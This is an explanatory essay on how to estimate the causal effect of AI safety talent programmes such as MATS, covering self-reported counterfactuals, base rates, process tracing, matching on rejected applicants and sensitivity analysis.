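Mueller, Gaus and Rech argued in 2014 for using self-estimated counterfactuals. Participants rate their present state, then what it would have been if they had not taken part, and the evaluator averages the differences. Each person serves as their own comparison, so the estimate doesn't depend on a separate group that may have differed from the start. If people could answer accurately, this method would be better than most comparison groups and far cheaper.

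Mueller and Gaus have since tested the method in 40 small randomised trials with 20 people each. Participants recruited online watched a seven-minute video about organ donation. In each trial they estimated the video's effect on attitudes or self-rated knowledge in two ways, first from viewers' own estimates of where they would have stood without it, and second by comparing viewers with people who had not seen it. The first method gave effects that were on average 0.12 standard deviations lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 lower to 0.08 higher. An error of 0.32 would have been as large as the video's effect on attitudes, but for attitudes alone the two methods differed by only 0.04. Neither viewers' education nor the order of the questions made a clear difference to the gap between the methods.

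This is good evidence that people can sometimes estimate their own counterfactual, but the conditions made the task unusually easy. The video lasted only seven minutes, so without it viewers would have been much as they were before watching. They needed only to remember that earlier state, and Mueller and Gaus accept that many may have done so. Viewers had also invested too little effort to feel much need to justify it.

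Mueller and Gaus say that the method might do less well with longer programmes, and that the longest delay anyone had tested was two weeks. In an earlier trial, they found it less accurate for what people did than for what they thought, which they attributed to the many other influences on behaviour. Whether someone gets an AI safety job depends on who is hiring and who else applies, as well as on the programme. On present evidence, the method could support a claim that a one-day workshop changed its participants' attitudes, but using it to claim an effect on their careers would be hard to justify.

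### Asking a better question

Programmes that still collect self-reported counterfactuals could at least ask for them in a more useful form. Smith and colleagues propose asking respondents for the percentage chance that they would be employed today if they had not taken part. An AI safety programme might ask, "If you had not been offered a place, what is the chance, out of 100, that you would now be working at least 20 hours a week on AI safety?" This wording specifies the outcome and the date, and lets evaluators subtract the average answer from the actual placement rate. If 80% of alumni are working in the field and their answers average 65%, the implied effect is 15 percentage points.

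Asking for percentages avoids the ambiguity of "possibly" and "probably", but it doesn't make people's estimates more accurate. McKenzie asked for percentages in Nigeria and the answers were still wrong, as were the Nairobi women's estimates of their own chances. According to the World Bank article, respondents also tend to choose 0, 50 or 100, and a 50 may be a rough estimate or may mean that they have no idea. Researchers have proposed asking afterwards whether the number was exact and, if not, what range the person had in mind.

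Smith and colleagues also propose asking respondents to imagine 100 similar people who had won places on the programme before the organisers unexpectedly cancelled it, and to estimate how many would be working full time today. Respondents would not have to judge their own talent or luck, and the success of the Nairobi question suggests that this could help. An AI safety programme that followed the Nairobi researchers would also ask how many of 100 similar people who did attend are working in the field, and subtract the first answer from the second.

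The question for MATS fellows needs to describe a cancelled programme so that they imagine people who were good enough to get in. The Nairobi researchers had allocated places at random, so the women who had applied and not got in were just like the participants, and the researchers could ask about them. MATS, however, admits few of its applicants and chooses them for their promise. Even if its fellows correctly estimated how many rejected applicants had entered AI safety, the difference between their two answers would still include all the selection bias.

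Programmes could improve this evidence by asking applicants, before the programme starts, to rate their skills and say what they expect to be doing in eighteen months if they are rejected. These forecasts might be too optimistic or too pessimistic, but the programme could not yet have affected them. Evaluators could also compare the early skill ratings with how alumni later remember their starting skills. BlueDot's estimate for its 2022 course is more believable because it drew on the plans in people's original applications instead of their memories.

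No one has yet shown that any of these questions gives accurate answers for an AI safety programme. If one programme ran a good comparison and also asked its fellows about the 100 people with a cancelled place, other programmes could learn how far to trust fellows' answers.

### What alumni are well placed to report

Alumni can report what happened during a programme much more reliably than what would have happened without it. In the 2024 survey, 82% of MATS alumni said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. The less helpful mentors were generally those who had very little time for their fellows or less experience of mentoring. MATS can use that finding when it chooses mentors, whatever the programme's effect on careers.

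Organisers can also use complaints to identify what they might change, and respondents can make them without having to imagine what would have happened if they hadn't taken part. One fellow said that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk had taken quite a lot of time away from research. Another felt out of place in the AI safety community after MATS and became less involved for a while. MATS had held a career fair in each of its previous four programmes, yet 39% of alumni said job recommendations would still benefit them.

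Surveys can also help evaluators decide what to measure by suggesting how a programme might work. When alumni were asked what had helped in job applications, 49% named research or technical skills, 38% named credentials that employers would recognise, and 8% said MATS had not contributed. Evaluators could then use a good comparison to check whether fellows do better on a blind test of research ability, as they should if skills matter most, or get more interviews even when their work is no better, as they should if credentials matter most.

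Some answers also contain facts that an evaluator can check. The survey could ask alumni who told them about the vacancy, when they first applied, and what other offers they had, instead of asking whether they would have got the job without the programme. An email might show that a mentor made the introduction a week before the employer created the post, or that the alumnus had accepted the job before the programme began.

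## When impact can be shown without a comparison group

A programme's effect is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so anyone who claims an effect has to estimate it. The estimate can come from a group of people who missed the programme, but it can also come from other evidence. Participants' own guesses are one such source, though a poor one, and evaluators can sometimes find a much better one.

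*When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The child's mother covered the clear nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came loose. The effect is clear without a control group because the bead had not moved before and would almost certainly have stayed put for the next ten seconds. Careers are much harder to predict, which limits how far the same reasoning can help a talent programme.

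### Base rates close to zero

Let $p$ again be the placement rate and $q$ the share of participants who would have reached the field anyway. If an evaluator knows that $q$ is no higher than some small number $\varepsilon$, then

$$p - \varepsilon \;\le\; \text{effect on participants} \;\le\; p.$$

A base rate is a comparison group of a kind, because it comes from watching other people, but the evaluator doesn't have to recruit anyone or follow them up. The rate has to be close to zero for the participants themselves, not just for the population they come from. In the earlier worked example, about 1% of software engineers worked in AI safety, but 60% of the people the programme admitted would have done so without its help.

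Established fellowships do not meet this condition. Kidd, arguing that MATS adds a great deal, said its fellows' alternative was to apply for funding and move to a research hub in the hope of finding a mentor. People who would move to another city to look for a mentor have a fair chance of entering the field anyway, even if he is right that this option is much worse. ARENA and ML4Good also prefer applicants who have already shown some commitment to AI safety, which raises the base rate further.

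A course for people who had never heard of AI safety would be easier to evaluate. In a hypothetical example, mathematics lecturers nominate 200 students, the organisers turn away anyone who already knows about the field, and 12 of the 200 (6%) work in it two years later. If at most 0.5% would have entered the field without the course, the effect is between 5.5 and 6 percentage points. The evaluator would still have to justify the 0.5%, because students could hear about AI safety from the news within two years, and those who agree to take such a course are probably more curious about it than their classmates.

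The closest real example is the 20 people on BlueDot's 2022 course who had other plans, or none, when they applied and then entered AI safety. It is plausible that few people like them would have entered the field without the course, but they had all applied to a course on AI alignment, which suggests they were already interested.

### Effects too large for other causes to explain

Glasziou and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for deciding when an effect is too dramatic to need a trial. It uses the rate ratio, which is how often the outcome occurs with the treatment divided by how often it occurs without it. Suppose the bead had been stuck for two hours, or 720 periods of ten seconds. It came out in the one period when the mother blew and in none of the others. Counting the zero as a half, to avoid dividing by zero, gives

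$$\frac{1/1}{0.5/720} = 1440.$$

"When are randomised trials unnecessary? Picking signal from noise" suggests that a ratio above 10 very probably reflects a real effect if chance would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time, though any threshold is a matter of judgement. Simulations suggest that a hidden difference between treated and untreated patients would have to be implausibly large to create, by itself, a ratio beyond 5 to 10. Smaller ratios have badly misled doctors. Non-randomised studies of hormone replacement therapy and of beta-carotene found relative risks of about 2, or one half, and pointed to the wrong conclusions.

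For a talent programme the ratio is $p/q$, where $p$ is the placement rate and $q$ is the share of participants who would have entered the field anyway. Since $p$ cannot exceed 100%, the ratio can be above 10 only if $q$ is below 10%. For a fellowship with a 78% placement rate, $q$ would have to be below 7.8%.

BlueDot's 2022 course cannot pass this test. BlueDot estimates that 18 participants worked in AI safety when they were admitted and 123 did two years later. If those 18 would have stayed in the field anyway, the ratio is at most 6.8, and it is that high only on the implausible assumption that nobody else would have entered the field without the course. If half of the 85 who already wanted to work in AI safety would have been doing so by then without the course, the ratio falls to about 2. The course may still have had a sizeable effect, but nobody could infer it from these numbers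 alone.

The predictability of the outcome matters as well as the size of the effect. Glasziou and colleagues rank conditions from the most predictable, such as a lodged object, to the least, such as a stroke that may or may not happen. Getting a job in AI safety is closer to the unpredictable end, because it may happen months after the programme and depends on vacancies that the programme does not control.

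The rule works better for skills. If none of a bootcamp's participants could complete a programming exercise on Monday and nearly all of them could on Friday, the organisers could reasonably credit the bootcamp, since few participants would have taught themselves that week. This would be good evidence that the bootcamp taught the skill, but not that it changed participants' careers.

### Before-and-after series

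A long record from before the programme can also stand in for the counterfactual, if it shows a stable pattern that would have continued without the programme. Glasziou and colleagues consider a portwine stain, a kind of birthmark, that has not changed for ten years and then improves within three months of laser treatment, which gives a rate ratio of 80. Anyone who doubted the change could photograph the stain every three months and ask examiners who did not know the dates to pick out the picture taken after treatment.

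Suppose that 10 people from one country enter AI safety in one year, 14 in the next and 20 in the third. A bootcamp then opens, and 28 enter in the fourth year. If we assume the figure would have stayed at 20, the bootcamp added 8 people. A straight line through the earlier years predicts about 25, which leaves about 3. But the numbers had been growing by roughly 40% a year, and on that trend about 28 people would have entered without the bootcamp.

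AI safety has grown too quickly for anyone to project with confidence how it would have grown without a particular programme. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, assumed in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that 100 to 500 people were working full time on alignment. MATS alone now counts over 630 researchers who have come through its programme. Organisers are also likely to open new programmes when interest and funding are rising, and these could also explain any growth that follows. An evaluator could check what happened in a similar country with no bootcamp, but that country would then be a comparison group.

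An individual's career history has the same weakness. When someone goes from five years in an unrelated job to a fellowship and then a post in AI safety, the sharp break may have come with their decision to change careers, which they made before applying to the fellowship.

A programme could give judges several pieces of each fellow's research, some written before the fellowship and some after, without saying which were which. If the judges consistently preferred the later work, that would show that the fellows had improved, though junior researchers usually improve with practice wherever they are.

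### Tracing how an outcome came about

The remaining alternative is to investigate one case closely. In process tracing, which grew out of the study of historical events, an investigator looks for evidence that one explanation predicts and its rivals do not. The World Bank's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation* frames the question as how an intervention produced an outcome. Contribution analysis, which comes from programme evaluation, starts from a theory of how the programme is meant to work and checks each step.

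*Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) combines the two methods in its title. A contribution claim needs a plausible theory, activities that took place as planned, evidence that each expected step happened, and an account of other influences. The paper's example is a hypothetical scheme that trains teachers to support girls better, after which the girls' test scores rise. If few teachers received the training, the scheme can hardly explain a widespread improvement. This is a hoop test, which seriously weakens an explanation that fails it but does not confirm one that passes. A rival explanation is that a local garment factory closed, leaving the girls more time to study. If no factory closed, that explanation can be ruled out.

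Evidence that would be very unlikely under any other explanation is called a smoking gun. Bayes' theorem shows why it counts for more. Write $M$ for the claim that the programme was essential, $\lnot M$ for the claim that it was not, and $E$ for a piece of evidence:

$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(\lnot M \mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\lnot M)} \times \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid \lnot M)}.$$

The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence. Befani and Mayne point out that praise from someone with a stake in a project is weak evidence, because that person would probably praise the project whether or not it had worked.

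The methods are designed to raise or lower confidence that a programme contributed to an outcome, not to measure its effect. Ton, Mayne and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to quantify a contribution, though they look for ways to give some sense of its importance. A programme may also have contributed to an outcome that would have happened without it. A mentor's introduction may have led to a fellow's job, for example, but the fellow might have got the same job by answering the advertisement a week later. An investigator therefore also has to examine what would have happened without the introduction, by finding out whether the fellow had seen the advertisement and whom else the employer was considering.

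### Apollo Research and Timaeus

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, is probably the strongest single case for an AI safety talent programme. Marius Hobbhahn, one of its founders, was among the 58 fellows in the MATS cohort of winter 2022–23, and Apollo launched in May 2023. In MATS's profile of him, *Marius Hobbhahn*, he says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders need to know and trust one another, and that at MATS they could get to know people and watch their research progress without committing to anything.

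MATS did not bring Hobbhahn into the field. According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*, he received $30,103 from the Long-Term Future Fund in July 2022 to do independent AI safety research alongside his doctorate, and already had a good record of publishing such research. He claims only that the organisation depended on MATS.

Hobbhahn has since been a mentor at MATS, and MATS quotes him when recruiting applicants, so he is not a disinterested witness. But founders have little reason to give away credit for their own organisation, and he describes a mechanism that others can check. Suppose a reader starts at 50% that MATS was essential, and thinks Hobbhahn would be 90% likely to say so if it was and 60% likely if it was not. His statement should then move the reader only to 60%. Finding messages from the time that were ten times more likely if his account is true than if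 it is false should move the reader from 60% to 94%.

| What to check | Would support the claim | Would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| When the founders met | They first got to know each other at MATS | They had worked together before it |
| When the plan began | No sign of it in Hobbhahn's 2022 grant application | A draft from before MATS |
| Other routes to co-founders | He had searched elsewhere and failed | Suitable people outside MATS were ready to join |
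| Why funders paid | Their notes cite work the team did at MATS | They were already looking for someone to start such a group |

The public record does not settle most of these. In its launch announcement, Apollo Research named eight starting members and said that many had worked together before, but it did not say where. The timing fits Hobbhahn's account, but it also fits the surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that many people would join a new organisation if somebody else took the lead, and that the main obstacle was bringing them together. That makes a place like MATS valuable, but he also named other places that could bring them together, including a hub in London.

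Apollo's exact team and plan would probably not exist if any of a dozen events had gone differently, but funders care more about whether someone would have started a similar organisation at about the same time. ARC Evals was already testing AI models for dangerous abilities when Apollo launched, although Apollo planned to focus on deception and to study models' internal workings as well as their behaviour.

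Others also contributed to Apollo besides MATS. The team that gave Hobbhahn a grant in 2022 lists Apollo among its outcomes, and Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $2,178,700 for Apollo's general support. Each contribution could have been essential, but a donor who credits every contributor with the whole of Apollo will count it several times.

The claim about Timaeus is more modest. Jesse Hoogland, its executive director, was in the same MATS cohort. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, he became interested during that time in how AI systems develop as they train, then helped organise two conferences that led to a research agenda called developmental interpretability. In MATS's 2024 alumni analysis, Hoogland said that something like this agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Testing this claim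 of acceleration means finding out who else was working towards the same ideas in early 2023 and how far they had got.

A funder can learn little about the average fellow from either case. Finding co-founders does not help someone who wants a job at an existing organisation, and Hobbhahn wrote in 2023 that the field was not close to hiring half of MATS fellows straight after the programme. A funder also cannot assume that the next cohort will produce another Apollo. MATS still brings researchers together, but someone with Hobbhahn's interests can now join Apollo instead of founding it.

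### Judging a programme by its rare successes

Some people who select participants expect the best three in a group of fifteen to achieve more than the other twelve combined. On that view, a funder should ask whether the programme caused its few great successes, not what its average effect was. This has some merit, because a programme's total effect on a cohort is the sum of its effects on each member. If it clearly caused one great success, the total is at least that large, unless it did comparable harm to others. Suppose a funder would have paid $5 million for Apollo to exist, and the whole cohort cost $3 million. If the programme caused Apollo to exist, the funder could call the money well spent without knowing what became of the other 57 fellows.

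Funders go wrong when they use such cases to predict what they will get next time. Apollo and Timaeus came from a single cohort of 58. At that rate, MATS's 630 researchers would have produced about 22 organisations of the same importance. If those two were the only ones, the true yield would be about a tenth of that. People talk about the founders who succeeded and seldom mention the cohorts that produced nobody comparable or the fellows who tried to start something and gave up.

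Choosing cases for their success also makes the causal evidence look better than it is. If 10% of MATS's first 446 fellows co-founded startups, there are about 45 founders. If MATS made no difference to any of them, but each had a 5% chance of showing convincing evidence of its impact by coincidence, about two would still look like strong cases. The most able founders, whose stories are the most impressive, may also be the most likely to have succeeded without the programme.

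Hobbhahn argued in his 2023 essay that nobody can reliably predict who the most productive researchers will be, so the field should support many candidates. If he is right, the cost of producing one such researcher includes the cost of all the places given to people who did not become one.

Glasziou and colleagues faced the same problem with the bead, because doctors are more likely to report a trick that worked. They looked for a case series and found one in which the method had worked for 15 of 19 children. MATS could similarly investigate every founder among its alumni, including those whose organisations failed, or a random sample of all its fellows, drawn before anyone knew their stories. It could also ask new fellows to write down their plans, likely collaborators and other offers on the day they accept a place. An investigator could then check a founder's later account against a record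 made before the programme had influenced it.

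## Comparing participants with rejected applicants and matched controls

Any programme that rejects applicants has a list of people who wanted to take part but didn't. An evaluator can find out what share of them work in AI safety eighteen months later and use it as an estimate of $q$, the share of participants who would have entered the field without the programme. The quality of the estimate depends on how closely the rejected applicants chosen for comparison resemble the participants.

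### Which non-participants to use

The simplest comparison group is everyone the programme rejected. In the worked example, 30% of the 900 rejected applicants entered the field, so comparing them with participants gives an effect of 50 percentage points, when the true effect is 20. That estimate would be right only if the selectors had chosen no better than a lottery, and selectors who run weeks of tests and interviews believe they do better than that.

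The crude gap in outcomes between participants and rejected applicants is still useful, because it sets an upper bound on the programme's effect if selectors favour people who would have entered the field anyway. In that case, a programme whose alumni entered the field at a rate only 5 percentage points higher than rejected applicants could not plausibly claim to have changed the careers of a third of its alumni.

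The next-ranked applicants make a better comparison group than all rejected applicants. Suppose the programme had ranked all its applicants, and 52 of the 100 just below the cutoff entered the field. The gap with participants would fall from 50 points to 28. Since 60 of the participants would have entered anyway, 20 of those points are the programme's effect and 8 are selection bias. Most of the original bias came from the other 800 rejected applicants, of whom only 27% entered the field. An evaluator would see only the 28-point gap and could not tell how much of it was the effect.

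To attribute all 28 points to the programme, the evaluator must assume that applicants ranked 101 to 200 had the same prospects as those ranked 1 to 100. That is more believable if rankings barely predict what people go on to do. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that a student group's scores did not predict how engaged its fellows became. But the group could observe only people it had admitted, and its scores might still have predicted differences between them and the people it rejected. An evaluator can also compare only applicants ranked just above and just below the admission line, as in a cutoff comparison.

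People who were offered a place and declined it passed the same selection as the participants, so they should be about as able. But their reasons for declining can bias the comparison. It will understate the programme's effect if they left for jobs at safety organisations, and overstate it if they had lost interest in the field. The best comparison is with people who declined for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a family illness. There are seldom many of them, since a programme like MATS makes only slightly more offers than it has places.

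### Matching and weighting

An evaluator can also adjust the rejected applicants to look more like the participants. Suppose that 70 of the 100 participants had done some AI safety research before applying, compared with 150 of the 900 people rejected. Of those 150, 90 (60%) entered the field, as did 180 (24%) of the other 750. A comparison group with the participants' mix of experience would therefore have entered at a rate of

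$$0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 24\% \approx 49\%.$$

The gap is now 31 points, of which 11 are selection bias.

Exact matches are harder to find when evaluators use more characteristics. Four characteristics with five levels each make 625 combinations, too many for exact matching among 1,000 applicants. Evaluators therefore often use a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a person with given characteristics takes part. They calculate it for everyone, then either pair each participant with a non-participant who has a similar score or give each non-participant a weight of $e/(1-e)$, where $e$ is the score. In the example, 70 of the 220 applicants with research experience got in, so each rejected applicant with that experience has a weight of 70/150. Those without it have a weight of 30/750, and the weighted average is again 49%.

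*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024), a review of forty years of research, sets out two conditions under which matching removes selection bias. The first is unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, participation is unrelated to how they would have done without the programme. The second is overlap, which means that every kind of participant has counterparts among the non-participants. If a fellowship admits everyone with two published safety papers, an evaluator will find no rejected applicants to match them with and must leave them out, even though they may be the few strong fellows from whom the organisers expect most of their impact.

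| Comparison group | Entered the field | Gap, in points | Selection bias left | What would remove the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 rejected | 30% | 50 | 30 | Selection no better than a lottery |
| All 900, weighted by earlier research | 49% | 31 | 11 | No other relevant differences |
| Next 100 in the ranking | 52% | 28 | 8 | Equal prospects on both sides of the line |

The most useful characteristics to match on are those that affect both who gets in and who would enter the field anyway. These include earlier research, applications to other programmes and to jobs, and prior involvement in AI safety through courses, local groups or paid work, which shows that someone was already heading for the field. Career stage also matters, because a student finishing a doctorate is about to change jobs anyway, whereas an engineer ten years into a career may not be. The programme must have recorded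 all of this before it made its decisions. Matching on something that happened later, such as attending a safety conference the following year, can hide part of the programme's effect.

Evaluators who match participants with other applicants on application scores alone will miss much of what selectors respond to. For applicants to its empirical research track in summer 2026, MATS calculated a score that gave 50% of the weight to research skills, 35% to technical execution and 15% to soft skills. Among those who reached the final stage, people who had applied in an earlier round had almost the same average score (2.51) as first-time applicants (2.44), but mentors ranked 25.9% of the returning applicants and only 14.6% of the first-time applicants.

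Evaluators can easily account for whether someone has applied before, since this is recorded on the application form. It is much harder to record how an applicant came across in an interview, whether a mentor already knew their work, or how much they wanted a career in AI safety. Motivation is the biggest problem, because almost everyone claims it on an application form and it probably has a large influence on who keeps trying after a rejection.

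### LaLonde's test

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether such adjustments work, using the National Supported Work Demonstration, the job scheme in one of the three American experiments described earlier. The experiment had shown that the scheme raised men's annual earnings by $886. LaLonde replaced the randomised control group with people from national surveys and tried to get the same answer with the statistical methods of the day.

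LaLonde mostly failed to reproduce the experiment's result using survey comparison groups. As Imbens and Xu recount, the men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while men in the two main survey groups had earned about $14,000 and $19,000. Compared with the richer group, trainees appeared to have lost $15,578 a year. When LaLonde adjusted for everything he had on record, his estimates ranged from a loss of $1,228 to a gain of $1,466, depending on the comparison group. Without the experiment, he would have had no good way to choose between them.

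Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalysed LaLonde's data in 1999 using propensity scores and reached the opposite conclusion. They used only men whose 1974 earnings were on record, about 62% of LaLonde's trainees. The experimental effect for these men was $1,794, and the propensity-score estimates were close to that. Dehejia and Wahba attributed this to comparing the trainees only with survey members who resembled them.

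Imbens and Xu reran the analysis with ten methods, including recent machine-learning methods. After they discarded people with no counterparts, the methods largely gave similar estimates. These estimates were also close to the experimental result when the comparison group came from one of the two surveys, but they were all negative when it came from the other, whereas the experiment showed a gain of $306. The negative estimates were too imprecise to rule out that gain. Most estimates were also negative in LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks 1974 earnings. Dehejia and Wahba's sample with the first survey appears to be an outlier.

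Even that favourable sample failed a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there cannot be one. Imbens and Xu estimated the effect of the training on earnings in 1975, before the training began, and every method found a large loss. The trainees and their matches must therefore have differed in some way that the remaining records did not capture, and the close agreement with the experiment on later earnings may have been luck. A study of Massachusetts lottery players, which had six years of earnings from before the draw, passed its placebo test easily.

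Talent programmes have an advantage over LaLonde because rejected applicants wanted the same place at the same time as participants, whereas his comparison groups were strangers who earned several times as much as the trainees. But an application form is unlikely to contain anything that predicts a career in AI safety as well as past earnings predict later earnings. A programme could run its own placebo test by matching on everything except, for example, the research that applicants published in the year before they applied. If participants had already published more than their matches, the matching has not made the groups comparable.

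### Matching on where people applied

Graduates of elite American colleges earn more than other graduates, but they were also more ambitious and able before they enrolled. To account for some of these usually unobserved differences, Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger in 2002 compared students who had applied to similar colleges and received similar acceptances and rejections, but had attended colleges of different selectivity. Where students apply partly reflects their ambitions, and the decisions they receive reflect essays and references that researchers never see.

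Among full-time workers, the earnings advantage of the more selective colleges disappeared. Ge, Isaac and Miller (2018), in *Elite Schools and Opting In*, repeated the analysis on the same survey but included people who worked part time or not at all. They again found no gain for men, but for women, attending a college whose average score on the SAT entrance exam was 100 points higher raised earnings by 14%. Dale and Krueger had left out many of the women who benefited because they studied only full-time workers. Talent programmes therefore have reason to follow all their applicants, not only those who find jobs.

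Critics object that turning down the best college that accepts you is an odd choice, so students who do it may be unusual in other ways. Ge and colleagues found that about 30% of their matched students had done so. It is somewhat reassuring that the choice is this common, but students may still make it for reasons that affect their later earnings.

AI safety programmes could copy the method by asking applicants where else they had applied and later asking what each programme decided. An evaluator could then take people who had applied to MATS, LASR Labs and ARENA and received offers from the first two, and compare those who chose MATS with those who chose LASR Labs. This would show which programme helped more. To compare either programme with no programme, the evaluator would need people who received the same offers and declined them all, and this group is small and unusual.

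Dale and Krueger also used a looser version that matches people only on their applications, which would let an evaluator include those whom every programme rejected. Two people who each applied to five safety fellowships probably have similar ambitions, but if one received four offers and the other none, selectors saw a difference that this version ignores. Either version needs several programmes to pool their records, because a single cohort would contain few people with any given combination of applications and decisions.

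### Three attempts close to the field

The Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, made an early attempt at such a comparison with its 2011 rationality mini-camp. The organisers compared participants with applicants who had passed the initial screening but not the final one. Both groups filled in a long anonymous survey covering topics such as income, happiness and friendships, and the organisers planned to repeat it a year later to see which group had improved more. They had considered admitting people at random, but chose the 25 they most wanted.

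One critic replied that any later difference was more likely to come from the organisers' skill at picking promising people than from a week's training. An organiser answered that they had not selected for room to grow. Younger applicants were less likely to get in because they had fewer accomplishments, but they probably had more growth ahead of them, so the comparison would make the camp look worse than it was. Both arguments are reasonable, and the comparison could not be used to tell which was right. The organisers noted which rejected applicants had come closest to admission, to check whether they later fared more like the participants or the other rejected applicants.

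A more recent example is Future Academy, a free six-month programme that introduced students and people early in their careers to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to problems including AI risk. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* compares its 21 fellows with the 30 highest-ranked applicants it had rejected. The programme was meant for newcomers, so the organisers had turned away dozens of people for being too involved already. They sensibly left them out of the comparison. They offered a $20 gift card for completing a survey, and 14 of the 30 replied.

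Staff scored each person's expected career contribution as 0, 1, 2 or 10. They multiplied the comparison group's total by 1.5, to scale it from 14 people to 21, and concluded that the result was about 40% lower than the fellows' total. But the fellows' total covers the 25 people who started the programme, not 21. The average score is 3.2 for the fellows and 2.1 for the 14 applicants, which is about a third lower.

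Even that depends largely on two of the 14 people in the comparison group, who account for 20 of its 29 points. If staff had given one of them a 2 instead of a 10, the group's average would have been less than half the fellows'. Staff had spent six months with the fellows but scored the comparison group from survey answers and, for four people, LinkedIn profiles. They had no starting scores for the comparison group. Impact Academy acknowledges that its staff were biased and that the comparison could have been more rigorous.

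The comparison was still useful for interpreting the fellows' own reports. In the survey, 92% of fellows said they had changed their career plans in ways that would increase their impact, but so did 71% of rejected applicants. Without a comparison group, the programme would have appeared to have changed almost every fellow's career plans.

In *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees*, Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) surveyed attendees of an effective altruism conference in Australia and a group of non-attendees, shortly before the conference and again six months later. They reached most of the non-attendees through a mailing list. In all, 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees answered both surveys. The evaluation cost about A$10,000, including some 100 hours of work.

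The groups differed widely at the start. Attendees had been to 5.7 effective altruism events in the previous six months, compared with 3.1 for the others, and had 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9. Fodor and Tidmarsh therefore compared how much each group changed. This method, called difference in differences, allows the groups to start at different levels but requires parallel trends, meaning that both would have changed by the same amount without the conference. Neither group changed much on any of the 20 measures except donations. Fodor and Tidmarsh attribute the difference in donations mainly to a few large annual donors and the timing of the survey.

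The most serious objection is that people may sign up for a conference when they are unusually enthusiastic and then drift back to normal. If so, attendees whose enthusiasm held steady for six months might have lost some of it without the conference, and the comparison would miss that benefit. One of the pair agreed in the comments that this was the study's biggest weakness. The pair had tried to recruit a better comparison group, people who were accepted but did not attend, but found too few. Pooling such people across several conferences might produce enough.

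Comparing changes would add little to comparing final levels when a programme's main outcome is entering the field. If nobody in either group worked in AI safety when they applied, both groups start at zero, so the difference is 28 points either way. Comparing changes is more useful for outcomes that people already have to some degree when they apply, such as research output or involvement in the field.

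### When rejected applicants get help elsewhere

People in comparison groups usually get some help elsewhere. Four of the 14 people in Future Academy's comparison group did something at least somewhat similar to the programme, including another fellowship and a career course. Evaluators call this contamination, but it is a problem only for some evaluation questions.

Suppose that 25 of the next 100 applicants in the worked example join a rival programme, which raises their chance of entering the field by 20 points. The rival then accounts for 5 of the 52 entrants in that group, and only 47 would have entered if there were no programmes at all. If the participants would have used rivals to the same extent, 60 of them would have entered without this programme but only 55 without any programme. The effect of this programme is therefore 20 points compared with the options that remain when it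 closes, and 25 points compared with a world without such programmes. Comparing participants with rejected applicants is a way to estimate the first of these effects.

Reapplication is a harder problem, because a rejected applicant can later join the same programme. According to MATS, returning applicants made up about a quarter of its summer 2026 round, and mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Some of the rejected group will therefore become MATS alumni during an eighteen-month follow-up. The study would then compare people admitted now with people admitted later or never, which makes the programme's effect look smaller.

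The evaluator should keep everyone in the group that the original decision put them in, including rejected applicants who later attend the programme or a rival. These applicants tend to be the most able and persistent of those the programme rejected, so dropping them would leave a weaker comparison group and exaggerate the effect. The evaluator should also report how many rejected applicants later received help and from whom. Measuring outcomes once before the next cohort begins also helps, because nobody in the comparison group will have attended the programme yet, though few participants may have found jobs by then.

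### How large a hidden difference would have to be

Matching cannot prove that no relevant factor is missing. But an evaluator can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a missing factor would have to be to account for the result, and readers can judge whether such a factor is likely. The method goes back to the argument over smoking, which *Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022) recounts. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Others replied that the gene would have to be at least as strongly associated with smoking as smoking was with cancer.

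The calculation is simplest for a trait that people either have or lack, such as being determined to work in AI safety. If the trait has the same effect in both groups and they differ in no other relevant way,

$$\text{selection bias} = (\text{difference in how common it is}) \times (\text{difference it makes to entering the field}).$$

A modest difference in determination would be enough to produce the 8 points of bias in the next-ranked comparison. Determined people would have to be 20 percentage points more common among participants than among the next 100 applicants, and 40 points more likely than others to enter the field. The differences would have to be much larger to explain all 28 points. For example, this would happen if every participant but only 41 of the next 100 applicants were determined, and 80% of determined people entered the field compared with 33% of others.

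Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a general limit that works with ratios. Let $R$ be the participants' rate of entering the field divided by the comparison group's. If a hidden trait is $a$ times as common among participants and makes people $b$ times as likely to enter the field, it can explain a ratio of at most $ab/(a+b-1)$. Setting $a$ and $b$ equal gives the smallest value that could explain the whole result, known as the E-value:

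$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}.$$

For the next-ranked group, $R$ is 80/52, or 1.54, and the E-value is 2.4. With only 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio extends down to about 1.24, which a trait with a strength of 1.8 could explain. Future Academy's 92% against 71% is a ratio of 1.3, for which *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives an E-value of 1.92. A difference in enthusiasm of that size between fellows and rejected applicants is plausible, and the sample is so small that chance alone could also explain the gap.

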